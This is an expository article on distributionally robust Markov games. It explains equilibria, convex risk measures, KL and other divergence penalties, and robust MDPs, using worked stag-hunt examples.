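# Distributionally robust Markov games: convex penalties on opponents' strategies and on unknown dynamics

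## Markov games, equilibria and what a player may be unsure of

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players who act repeatedly in a world that changes with what they do. In each round every player chooses an action, and these actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next round's starting state. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it in *Stochastic games* as the first general dynamic model of a game. Researchers have since applied it to pricing, advertising and fisheries, and it is the usual framework for reinforcement learning with more than one learner.

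In the ordinary theory, a player knows the probability of each action the others might choose and of each way the world might respond. Players in a distributionally robust Markov game have only estimates of these probabilities, so they look for strategies that still do reasonably well when the estimates are wrong.

### The ordinary game

A finite Markov game has n players, a finite set of states and, for each player i, a finite set of actions. A joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) lists one action per player. When the players choose a in state s, player i receives the reward r_i(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A Markov game with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty, and one with a single state and a single round is a matrix game.

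Some papers fix a horizon of H rounds and add up the rewards. Others let play run forever and keep the total finite by multiplying a reward t rounds ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The expected total is then the same as in an undiscounted game that stops with probability 1 − γ after each round. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, approximate a discounted game to within an error of order δ by cutting it off after about log(1/δ)/(1 − γ) rounds. For γ = 0.9 and an error of 1%, that is 46 rounds. The fixed-horizon version is easier to compute with because one can start at the last round and work backward.

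A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A Markov policy π_i gives player i one mixed strategy for each state and round, regardless of the earlier history. It is stationary if the mixed strategy in each state is the same in every round. The symbol π_-i stands for the policies of everyone except i. Against opponents with fixed Markov policies, a player gains nothing from a policy that depends on the whole history. As Daskalakis and colleagues note, the player then faces a single-agent Markov decision process, and some deterministic Markov policy is a best response. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this reduction holds only while the opponents' policies stay fixed, so it fails when they are learning too.

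Two functions measure how well a player is doing. V_i(s, h) is player i's expected total reward from round h onwards, starting in state s, and Q_i(s, a, h) is the same total if the players choose the joint action a now and follow their policies afterwards:

Q_i(s, a, h) = r_i(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_i(s′, h + 1)

V_i(s, h) = the average of Q_i(s, a, h) when the players draw a from their policies

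V_i is zero after the last round, so the calculation runs backwards from round H. In a discounted game with stationary policies, γ multiplies the sum and the index h disappears. For a fixed state and round, Q_i is a table with one payoff per joint action. A finite-horizon Markov game is therefore a sequence of matrix games whose payoffs include the value of later games.

Here V and Q always denote payoffs, which players maximise, while an imagined adversary takes an infimum. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024), players minimise losses instead. A loss is a payoff with its sign flipped, so results in that form carry over once we swap maximum with minimum and supremum with infimum.

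### A stag hunt

Two hunters choose simultaneously, and without communicating, whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. The row player's payoffs are as follows, and the column player's are symmetric.

| | Other plays stag | Other plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 2 | 2 |

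Suppose the row player believes the other player will choose stag with probability 0.6. Choosing stag then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, while hare gives a certain 2. A risk-neutral player, who cares only about the expected payoff, therefore plays stag. The two choices have equal expected payoffs when the probability is 0.5.

Suppose the hunters play on two successive days and the game has two states, a stocked forest and an empty one where every payoff is 0. The forest is stocked on the first day. The row player believes that a successful stag hunt leaves it stocked for the next day with probability 0.9, and that it stays stocked for certain after any other outcome. On the last day, a stocked forest is worth 2.4 to the row player, who hunts stag against an opponent who again does so with probability 0.6. On the first day, Q is 4 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 6.16 for stag/stag, 0 +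 2.4 = 2.4 for stag/hare and 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 for hare. Stag is therefore worth 0.6 × 6.16 + 0.4 × 2.4, or about 4.66, against 4.4 for hare. The row player still hunts stag, but the margin is smaller than in the one-day game because a successful stag hunt may leave the forest empty the next day.

### Nash equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium

The other hunter's 0.6 has so far come from nowhere. An equilibrium ties the players' choices to each other. In the terms of Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, one list of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in it does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the list it counters, and an equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. For a Markov game, write V_i(s; π) for player i's value from the start when everybody follows the policies π. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if

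V_i(s; π_i, π_-i) ≥ V_i(s; π′_i, π_-i)

for every player i, every starting state s and every alternative policy π′_i. Nobody gains by changing policy alone. If someone could gain, but never more than δ, the equilibrium is δ-approximate.

The one-day stag hunt has three Nash equilibria. Both hunters go for stag and get 4 each, both go for hare and get 2 each, or both choose stag with probability one half, which makes each indifferent between stag and hare and gives each an expected payoff of 2. The expected 0.6 does not occur in any of the three. Nash observed that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, but not necessarily in other games. In the hunt the payoffs differ, and a hunter cannot tell from the definition of equilibrium which one the other hunter has in mind.

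Every finite discounted game has at least one Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, trace the result to Shapley for two-player zero-sum games and to Fink for the general case, and give their own proof using a rule for adjusting policies. In each state, the rule adds to each action's probability the amount by which that action beats the player's current value (or zero, if it does not), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For example, if the row player in the one-day hunt mixes evenly against 0.6, the mix is worth 2.2 and stag beats it by 0.2, so the rule moves the weight on stag from 0.5 to 0.7/1.2, about 0.58. If the rule leaves a profile unchanged, no player has a better action available, so the profile is an equilibrium. Since the rule is continuous,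 Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a profile exists. The theorem gives no efficient way to find one, and applying the rule repeatedly need not converge.

Complexity theorists describe this difficulty using a class of search problems called PPAD. These problems always have a solution, because a path with a known starting point has to end somewhere, but the path can be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for the whole class, and no such algorithm is known. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games with several players. Chen and Deng extended the result to two players, and according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), it also holds for approximate equilibria whose permitted error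 shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. Matrix games are a special case of Markov games, so computing equilibria in Markov games is at least as hard, and robustness alone does not remove this hardness.

A coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, is a joint distribution over play from which no player gains by committing to a fixed alternative before the draw. The players need not randomise independently; if they do, the condition is the same as Nash's. For example, suppose both hunters see the same coin toss and hunt stag on heads and hare on tails. Each gets 3 on average. A hunter who decides beforehand to ignore the coin gets 2 by hunting hare, or an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 by hunting stag. Neither hunter gains by ignoring the coin, so the joint distribution it produces is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

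Such equilibria are easy to compute in matrix games. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, point to linear programming for exact solutions and no-regret learning for approximate ones. In no-regret learning, each player adjusts over many repeated plays until no fixed action would have done noticeably better in hindsight. In a Markov game with a finite horizon, the same computation can be done one round at a time, starting from the last.

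Players can carry out the correlated plan only if they see a common signal, such as the coin, and have a reason to obey it. Without the coin, hunters who each still choose stag half the time mismatch on half of all days and average only 2. Mazumdar and colleagues add that a coarse correlated equilibrium may put weight on strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. It is hard to see why a player would stick to such a strategy.

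### Three sources of uncertainty

Even if every number in the calculation is right, the hunter who chose stag because 2.4 exceeds 2 does not know what the other hunter will do today. Stag yields 4 on six days in ten, on average, and nothing on the other four. The expected payoff already accounts for this known randomness in the opponent's mixed strategy, and no amount of data removes it. A player might still reasonably prefer a sure 2 to a gamble with an expected payoff of 2.4.

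If the 0.6 itself is wrong and the opponent in fact chooses stag with probability 0.4, stag is worth 1.6 and hare is the better choice. This mistake is easy to make with a small sample. In ten earlier hunts, an opponent with a true probability of 0.4 has about a one in six chance of choosing stag six or more times. Opponents also depart from their expected mixing because they learn, make errors or are playing towards another equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues cite many experiments in which people optimise imperfectly and do not play their Nash strategies. A longer record helps only to the extent that the opponent's behaviour stays the same while the record accumulates.

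Finally, the nominal model may be wrong. It is the player's best estimate of the transition probabilities P and rewards r. If the stag is actually worth 3 to each hunter, hunting it brings 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, less than the hare, even though the opponent behaves as expected. Errors in the transition probabilities can also change the best move, because they affect what the player can expect to earn later. In the two-day hunt, if the forest stays stocked after a kill with probability 0.7 instead of the nominal 0.9, stag on the first day is worth about 4.37, just under the 4.4 for hare. The best first move therefore changes, even with that day's rewards unchanged. Robust decision processes address this kind of error for a single agent.

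A player may know little about the opponents and much about the environment, or the reverse. In poker, the rules fix the rewards and the odds of every card, so a player is unsure only about the other players. When two vehicles run the same known software on unfamiliar ground, only the environment is uncertain. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, argue that a model must separate these two kinds of uncertainty also because opponents' strategies change over time, while the randomness of the environment follows a fixed law.

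A player may not be able to tell from payoffs alone which of the two is at fault. A hunter who has averaged 1.8 a day from hunting stag cannot tell whether the partner turned up 45% of the time for a stag worth 4, or 60% of the time for a stag worth 3. The difference starts to matter when the hunter hunts in the same forest with a different partner.

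## Convex risk measures and divergence penalties

A hunter who doubts the 0.6 needs to express that doubt as a number comparable with the hare's certain 2. Banks face a similar problem when they decide how much capital to hold against an uncertain position, and game theorists have borrowed the mathematics that finance developed for it. This mathematics describes a measure of risk in two equivalent ways, either by a short list of properties it should have or through an imagined adversary who replaces the player's probabilities with worse ones but incurs a penalty for doing so.

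### Three axioms

Let X be a random payoff, such as the 4 or 0 from hunting stag. A risk measure ρ assigns a single number ρ(X) to it, and lower numbers are better. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, call ρ a convex measure of risk if it has three properties:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). A payoff that is never lower is never riskier.
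- Translation invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m for every constant m. A sure extra payment of m lowers the risk by exactly m, so risk has the same units as payoffs.
- Convexity: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1. A blend of two payoffs is no riskier than the weighted average of their separate risks, so diversifying does no harm.

If ρ(0) = 0, then ρ(X) is the smallest amount of capital that must be added to the position to make it acceptable. A player who maximises payoffs can instead work with −ρ(X), the risk-adjusted value of X, which is the sure payment the player regards as exactly as good as X. Hare has a risk-adjusted value of 2 under every such ρ. The expected payoff is the special case −ρ(X) = E[X].

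Value at Risk, the risk measure that banks use most, is not convex. At the 5% level, it is the smallest amount of capital that keeps the probability of a loss at or below 5%. Consider two independent bets that each pay 1 with probability 0.96 and lose 10 with probability 0.04. Either bet alone loses less than 5% of the time, so it needs no capital. A portfolio containing half of each bet loses at least 4.5 with probability 7.8%, so its Value at Risk is 4.5. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, list this penalty on diversification among the measure's deficiencies, along with its neglect of unlikely extreme losses.

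An earlier theory by Artzner and colleagues also required positive homogeneity, meaning ρ(tX) = tρ(X) for every t ≥ 0. Risk measures with this additional property are called coherent. Föllmer and Schied dropped the requirement because risk can grow faster than the size of a position, for instance when a large holding is hard to sell.

### The adversary behind the axioms

Föllmer and Schied proved that every convex risk measure has an adversary behind it. If the number of outcomes is finite, ρ is a convex risk measure if and only if there is a penalty function D, with values that may be infinite, such that

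ρ(X) = sup over p of { E_p[−X] − D(p) }

where p ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes. Risk is thus the worst expected loss after subtracting a penalty on the distribution that produces it. With the signs reversed, the risk-adjusted value is

−ρ(X) = inf over p of { E_p[X] + D(p) }.

An adversary chooses p to minimize the player's expected payoff plus a penalty D(p). According to *Convex Hedging in Incomplete Markets* (2016), the penalty describes "how seriously the probabilistic model" is taken. The player takes p seriously when D(p) is small and ignores it when D(p) is infinite.

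For any fixed p, the expression E_p[−X] − D(p) satisfies the three axioms, and so does the supremum of such expressions, which proves one direction. For the other direction, Föllmer and Schied construct the penalty from ρ. They call a payoff acceptable if its risk is at most zero, and let D(p) be the largest expected loss that any acceptable payoff has under p. Then ρ(X) is at least the supremum over p of E_p[−X] − D(p). Suppose it were strictly larger for some payoff Y, and pick a constant m between the two values. Then Y + m has positive risk, so it is not acceptable. The acceptable payoffs form a closed convex set, so a hyperplane separates Y + m from all of them. By monotonicity, the hyperplane's coefficients all have the same sign, so they can be rescaled to a probability distribution p. Under this p, the expected loss of Y + m exceeds D(p), so E_p[−Y] − D(p) exceeds m. This contradicts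 the choice of m, which is larger than every such expression.

To apply the theorem to games, Mazumdar and colleagues add a reference distribution q and choose a penalty D(p, q) that measures how far p is from q. The reference can be the opponents' expected mixed strategy or the nominal transition probabilities. The penalties below are never negative and are zero at p = q, so the adversary can always choose p = q without penalty. The risk-adjusted value is therefore at most the expected payoff under q.

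The theory also extends to uncertainty about the payoff itself. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that a convex risk measure made robust by a convex uncertainty set keeps the three properties and has a dual representation with its own penalty.

### The Kullback-Leibler penalty

The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy:

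KL(p, q) = Σ_ω p(ω) log( p(ω) / q(ω) )

Here ω runs over the outcomes and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. The adversary pays (1/τ)KL(p, q), so a larger τ makes distortion cheaper and the player more cautious. The adversary's problem has an exact solution:

inf over p of { E_p[X] + (1/τ)KL(p, q) } = −(1/τ) log E_q[exp(−τX)]

To derive it, write Z for E_q[exp(−τX)] and define a new distribution

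p*(ω) = q(ω) exp(−τX(ω)) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for X gives

X(ω) = −(1/τ) log Z − (1/τ) log( p*(ω) / q(ω) ).

Now average both sides under an arbitrary p and add the penalty. The first term is a constant. The logarithms combine, because log(p/q) − log(p*/q) = log(p/p*), and the result is

E_p[X] + (1/τ)KL(p, q) = −(1/τ) log Z + (1/τ)KL(p, p*).

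Only the last term depends on p. Its minimum is zero, attained at p = p*, which proves the formula. The adversary's best response p* is an exponentially tilted version of q. The tilting multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(−τX) and rescales, which shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones.

In the one-day stag hunt, q(stag) = 0.6. With τ = 1, Z is 0.6 × exp(−4) + 0.4 × exp(0), or about 0.411, and stag is worth −log 0.411, about 0.89. The adversary lowers the probability that the partner hunts stag from 0.6 to 0.011/0.411, about 0.03. Under that distribution the expected payoff is 0.11, and the divergence penalty adds the other 0.78. Hare is still worth 2, so this hunter chooses hare. Other values of τ give the following results.

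| τ | Adversary's probability of stag | Risk-adjusted value of stag |
|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The hunter switches to hare at τ = ½ log 1.5, just above 0.2. The adversary's probability of stag is then 0.4, whereas a risk-neutral hunter would be indifferent at 0.5. The difference arises because the divergence penalty adds 0.4 to stag's expected payoff of 1.6, making it equal to the hare's 2.

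As τ goes to zero, exp(−τX) is approximately 1 − τX, so the formula tends to the expected payoff E_q[X]. A slightly risk-averse player, with small τ, subtracts about τ/2 times the variance of X from this expectation. As τ goes to infinity, the worst outcome dominates the average inside the logarithm, and the value falls to the lowest payoff that has positive probability under q. In the hunt, the value of stag lies between 0 and −log(0.4)/τ, which is about 0.92/τ.

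A value of τ can be interpreted only relative to the units of the payoffs. If the hunters' payoffs were in cents rather than dollars, each would be a hundred times larger, and τ would have to be a hundred times smaller to describe the same attitude.

The same formula also arises without an adversary. A hunter who fully trusts the 0.6 but ranks gambles by the average of an exponential utility, 1 − exp(−τx), would also trade the stag for a sure 0.89 when τ = 1. Föllmer and Knispel credit de Finetti with showing that, among monotone and translation-invariant risk measures, only the entropic ones match a utility function in this way. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Weber explain that a concave utility expresses classical risk aversion, whereas the convexity of ρ expresses aversion to the risk that the model is wrong. With the KL penalty, however, an observer who sees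 a hunter choose hare cannot tell which of these two attitudes led to the choice.

### Other divergences

KL belongs to a family called φ-divergences. Each starts from a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and averages it under the reference distribution:

D_φ(p, q) = Σ_ω q(ω) φ( p(ω) / q(ω) )

Mazumdar and colleagues print the weight as p instead of q, which appears to be a slip. Föllmer and Knispel give the definition with q. The function φ(t) = t log t gives KL, and φ(t) = −log t gives reverse KL, which swaps the roles of p and q. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, comes from φ(t) = ½|t − 1|. The table compares these divergences, and its last column gives the value of stag in the one-day hunt with τ = 1. In the table, "Lipschitz" means that the penalty never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the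 probabilities.

| Penalty | Formula | Finite if p uses outcomes with q = 0? | Lipschitz on all distributions? | Metric? | Value of stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Σ p log(p/q) | No | No | No | 0.89 |
| Reverse KL | Σ q log(q/p) | Yes, if p > 0 wherever q > 0 | No | No | 1.13 |
| General φ-divergence | Σ q φ(p/q) | Only if φ grows at most linearly | Depends on φ | Usually not | Depends on φ |
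| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p − q\| | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.60 |

The support of q is the set of outcomes to which q gives positive probability. How a penalty treats outcomes outside this set matters most when a player is overconfident. Suppose the hunter believes that the partner always hunts stag, so q(stag) = 1. With a KL penalty, stag is worth the full 4 however large τ is, because the adversary would incur an infinite penalty for introducing any chance of hare. At τ = 1, reverse KL lowers the value to 2.39 and total variation lowers it to 1. A KL penalty therefore protects against wrong probabilities but not against possibilities that the player has left out, which is a weakness if q comes from a small sample in which some action never appeared.

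Total variation has its own drawback, because the adversary tends to move either none of the probability or all of it. In the original hunt, with q(stag) = 0.6, each unit of probability moved from stag to hare lowers the hunter's expected payoff by 4 and adds 1/τ to the adversary's penalty. If τ is below 0.25, the adversary does not move any probability and stag keeps its full value of 2.4. If τ is above 0.25, the adversary moves all of it to hare. Under KL, the first small distortion adds almost no penalty, so the adversary always distorts a little, and the value changes smoothly with τ.

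Some later theorems assume that the penalty is Lipschitz. Gonzales and colleagues assume it is Lipschitz in p to prove that equilibria exist and are stable. Mazumdar and colleagues assume that the environment penalty is Lipschitz in the reference q for their sample-size theorem. Total variation satisfies both assumptions. KL, the leading example in both papers, satisfies neither on the full set of distributions. Its slope in p contains the term log(p/q), which goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, and its slope in q is −p/q, which is unbounded as q approaches zero. If every probability stays above some positive floor, both slopes are bounded and KL satisfies both assumptions, but its Lipschitz constant grows as the floor drops.

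If no payoff changes by more than c, the player's risk-adjusted value changes by at most c. This follows from monotonicity and translation invariance, so it holds for every penalty, even one that is not Lipschitz.

Mazumdar and colleagues' result on computing equilibria requires a different property, joint convexity. The opponent penalty must be convex in the pair (p, q), not just in p. Every φ-divergence is jointly convex.

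None of these results requires the penalty to be a metric, that is, a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. KL is not symmetric, although people often speak of a KL "ball". For example, the KL divergence between the hunter's reference and the adversary's tilted distribution at τ = 1 is 0.78 in one direction and 1.51 in the other.

### Penalties and ambiguity sets

Much of the literature on robust decisions uses an ambiguity set instead of a graded penalty. The player chooses a set of distributions and evaluates X by its lowest expected payoff over that set. The set is often a ball around q, defined by a φ-divergence or an optimal-transport distance. In *Distributionally Robust Games* (Bauso, Gao and Tembine, 2018), for example, each player minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions of the state of nature within a φ-divergence ball of fixed radius.

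An ambiguity set is a penalty that is zero inside the set and infinite outside. Some φ-divergences have this form. For example, let φ be zero up to t = 2 and infinite beyond. The adversary can then at most double the probability of each outcome, without penalty. In the hunt, the probability of hare rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so stag is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. This is the average payoff over the worst half of the outcomes, a risk measure known as Average Value at Risk. It is coherent, as are all risk measures that come from ambiguity sets.

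The reverse does not hold. Gonzales and colleagues prove that no fixed ambiguity set reproduces the KL penalty, and their proof uses positive homogeneity. For any set P and any t ≥ 0,

inf over p in P of E_p[tX] = t · inf over p in P of E_p[X],

because the factor t comes out of each expectation. Doubling every payoff must therefore double the value. Now take a gamble that pays 0 or −1 with equal probability. With τ = 1, its entropic value is −log((1 + e)/2), about −0.62. If the payoffs double to 0 or −2, the value is −log((1 + e²)/2), about −1.43, whereas twice the original value is only −1.24. The entropic value is not positively homogeneous, so no ambiguity set can match it for every payoff. The stag hunt shows the same thing. If we double the payoffs, the risk-adjusted value of stag at τ = 1 rises only from 0.89 to 0.92, while hare goes from 2 to 4.

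This agrees with Föllmer and Schied's remark that a convex risk measure is coherent exactly when the penalty they construct for it takes only the values zero and infinity. The KL penalty takes every value in between.

For one given payoff, however, a penalty and a set can lead to the same adversary. Suppose the adversary must keep KL(p, q) at or below a radius δ and otherwise pays nothing. The standard method for such a problem is to attach a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint, which turns it into a price:

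inf over p of { E_p[X] + λ( KL(p, q) − δ ) }

For a fixed λ, this is the penalised problem with λ = 1/τ, apart from the constant −λδ. The right λ is the one that makes the adversary use the whole radius. Bauso and colleagues find that, for general φ-divergences, the worst distribution satisfies φ′(p/q) = (loss − μ)/λ, where μ is a second multiplier that keeps the total probability at one. For KL, φ′(t) is log t + 1, and solving for p/q gives the exponential tilt again.

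In the stag hunt with τ = 1, the adversary's distribution has a divergence of 0.78 from q. An adversary with a KL ball of radius 0.78 and no penalty would choose the same distribution, but the value of stag would be 0.11 instead of 0.89, because the penalised value includes the penalty of 0.78. Föllmer and Knispel include this difference, δ/τ, when they relate the two values. Gonzales and colleagues state that the two values are equal, but their own derivation contains the extra term λδ. A ball that gave stag a value of 0.89 would need a radius of about 0.30, and its worst distribution would give stag a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.03.

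The matching radius also depends on the payoffs. It is 0.78 for stag, 0.91 for stag with doubled payoffs and zero for hare, where a distortion would incur a penalty without changing the payoff. A single penalty thus corresponds to a different ball for each action and, in a Markov game, for states with different continuation values. A fixed ball places the same limit on the adversary regardless of the payoffs. Once its radius reaches 0.92, the adversary can make the opponent certain to play hare, which reduces the value of stag to 0. Under the KL penalty, that value only approaches 0 as τ grows.

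The two models also differ when a gamble is repeated, for example over 100 independent hunts. The KL penalty adds up over independent payoffs, so with τ = 1 each hunt is still worth 0.89, however many there are. If the adversary instead has a single KL budget of 0.78 for the joint distribution of all 100 hunts, it can distort each one only slightly. Föllmer and Knispel show that the gap between the value per repetition and the ordinary expected payoff shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n repetitions. With 100 hunts the value per hunt is about 2.15, so this hunter goes for the stag.

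## Penalising unknown transitions and rewards

When a player's partners follow fixed and known policies, the player faces a Markov decision process in which only the transition probabilities P and the rewards r remain uncertain. People usually estimate P from records of past transitions, and small errors in the estimate can change the best policy, as they did in the two-day hunt. The standard protection for a single decision-maker is the robust Markov decision process, which uses ambiguity sets, and a version with penalties came later.

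### One ambiguity set for each state and action

In the usual formulation, each state s and action a has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions of the next state. The player chooses a policy, and an adversary who sees it then chooses distributions from these sets to minimise the policy's expected total reward. The player wants the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible. The formulation comes from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

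Iyengar builds these sets from data. If the player has tried action a in state s n times, the observed frequencies give the nominal distribution, and the set contains every distribution within a certain KL radius of it. For large n, the right radius is a quantile of the chi-square distribution divided by 2n. Suppose an action has led 40 times out of 50 to a state worth 5 and otherwise to a state worth 0. At 95% confidence the radius is 0.038, which lets the adversary lower the probability of the good state from 0.80 to 0.68. The expected value of the next state then falls from 4 to 3.41. With 500 observations in the same proportions, it falls only to 3.82.

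Iyengar also assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices anywhere else. The set of all possible models is then a Cartesian product of the sets 𝒫(s, a), just as a rectangle contains every combination of an allowed width and an allowed height. Under this assumption the player's best worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

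V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · inf over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) }

Randomising does not help here. Each action has its own set, so the worst case of a mixture is the average of the actions' worst cases, which cannot exceed the best of them. Grand-Clément also covers a weaker form of rectangularity, with one set per state, where the adversary's choices for different actions may depend on each other. If these sets are convex, some stationary policy is still optimal, but it may have to randomise.

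### Why the equation has exactly one solution

The right-hand side of the equation defines a rule T that turns any guess V into a new guess TV. If two guesses V and W differ by at most c in every state, their averages under any fixed distribution p also differ by at most c. The same bound holds for their lowest averages over 𝒫(s, a). The distribution that gives W its lowest average gives V an average at most c higher, so V's lowest average is at most c above W's, and the same argument works with V and W exchanged. Multiplying by γ reduces the bound to γc, and taking the maximum over actions does not increase it, so TV and TW differ by at most γc in every state.

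A rule with this property is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point. Applying T repeatedly to any initial guess converges to that point, and each application multiplies the error by at most γ. For γ = 0.9, 22 applications reduce the error to less than a tenth of its initial size.

Each repetition requires finding the worst distribution for every state and action. For a KL ball, Iyengar reduces this to a search over a single number, the Lagrange multiplier. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui write that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". But in Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, the robust method took almost twice as long as the ordinary one, though both needed about 150 repetitions. With 2,000 states, it took nearly five times as long.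 Iyengar had not optimised the code, however, and used a simpler approximation of the KL sets.

Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on random problems where the player decides when to stop and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the nominal model was correct, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case within the ambiguity sets. The worst-case comparison favours the robust policy by design, since that policy maximises the worst-case reward. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why the loss under the nominal model was small.

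### Replacing the set with a penalty

The environment penalty removes the hard limit. The adversary may choose any distribution P̃ of the next state but pays for its divergence from the nominal P:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · inf over P̃ of { P̃V + (1/β) D(P̃, P) }

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Here P is the nominal distribution after action a in state s, and P̃V is the average of V under P̃. As with τ, a larger β means a more cautious player. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, call this a soft robust Markov decision process, which includes the version with ambiguity sets as a special case. The contraction argument carries over unchanged because the penalty does not depend on V.

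Take the same action as before, whose next state is worth 5 with nominal probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The mean is 4. With a KL penalty and β = 0.5, the entropic formula gives

−2 log(0.8 · exp(−2.5) + 0.2) ≈ 2.65.

The adversary lowers the probability of the good state to about 0.25. The expected value under this distribution is 1.24, and the penalty adds 1.41, for a total of 2.65. If the immediate reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, Q falls from 4.6 to about 3.39. Another action with the same reward that always leads to a state worth 3 has a Q of 3.7, so the cautious player prefers it. The two actions are equally good at β ≈ 0.38.

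If the hunter in the two-day hunt trusts the partner's probability of 0.6 but penalises the transitions, hare becomes the better first move once β exceeds about 0.96. At that point, the adversary has lowered the probability that the forest stays stocked after a kill from 0.9 to 0.48. Without a penalty term, a probability of 0.72 would make the hunter indifferent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a soft robust process is equivalent to a risk-sensitive one, in which the player trusts the nominal model but dislikes risk. In the risk-sensitive process,

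Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − γ · ρ(V(s′)),

where s′ follows the nominal distribution and ρ is the convex risk measure whose penalty is (1/β)D. The two processes have the same V and Q for every stationary policy, and the same optimal values. For a single round, this is the duality between risk measures and adversaries. Over many rounds, the adversary could in principle distort the same transition differently on each visit. Zhang and colleagues show that it gains nothing by doing so, and that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for the player.

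If the policy is random, this definition applies the risk measure to each action separately and then averages over the player's actions. An older approach, the Markov risk measure, also applies the risk measure to the randomness in the action. The two agree for deterministic policies. The robust problem corresponding to a Markov risk measure generally has an uncertainty set that changes with the policy, and gradient methods may get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Zhang and colleagues show that for the soft robust process, exact gradient ascent on the action probabilities approaches the best policy, provided every state keeps a positive probability of being visited.

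This gradient is harder to follow from data, because it is an average over the adversary's transitions and the data come from the nominal ones. For the KL penalty, Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the average of exp(−βV) from recorded transitions and then take its logarithm. Their error bound contains the factor exp(β/(1 − γ))/β, and the required number of samples grows with the square of this factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is smallest at β = 0.1, and raising β to 0.5 multiplies the required number of samples by about 120. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the exponential growth is unavoidable, but they cite related results suggesting that it is. The factor also grows without limit as β approaches zero and the problem becomes an ordinary decision process, but this growth is probably an artefact of the proof.

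### Uncertain rewards

Mazumdar and colleagues introduce their risk-averse Markov games as covering uncertainty in both rewards and transitions. The environment term in their formula, however, is

inf over P̃ of { R + P̃V + D(P̃, P) },

and the adversary chooses only P̃. The reward R is a fixed number that passes through the infimum unchanged. A hunter who believes the stag is worth 4 when it is worth 3 gets no protection from this term, whatever the value of β. The formula as printed also adds a present reward to a V that Mazumdar and colleagues define as a loss. If V is a payoff instead, it is the equation for Q above with γ = 1 and the factor 1/β included in D.

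To protect against wrong rewards, one can let the adversary replace r(s, a) with another number r̃ at a cost C:

Q(s, a) = inf over r̃ of { r̃ + C(r̃, r(s, a)) } + γ · inf over P̃ of { P̃V + (1/β) D(P̃, P) }

Suppose the player knows only that the reward lies within δ(s, a) of its nominal value r(s, a). The penalty is zero for rewards in this interval and infinite for rewards outside it, so the adversary chooses the lowest reward in the interval. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with r(s, a) − δ(s, a) in place of r(s, a). If the stag in the one-day hunt is worth between 3 and 5, the hunter plans for 3 and takes the hare.

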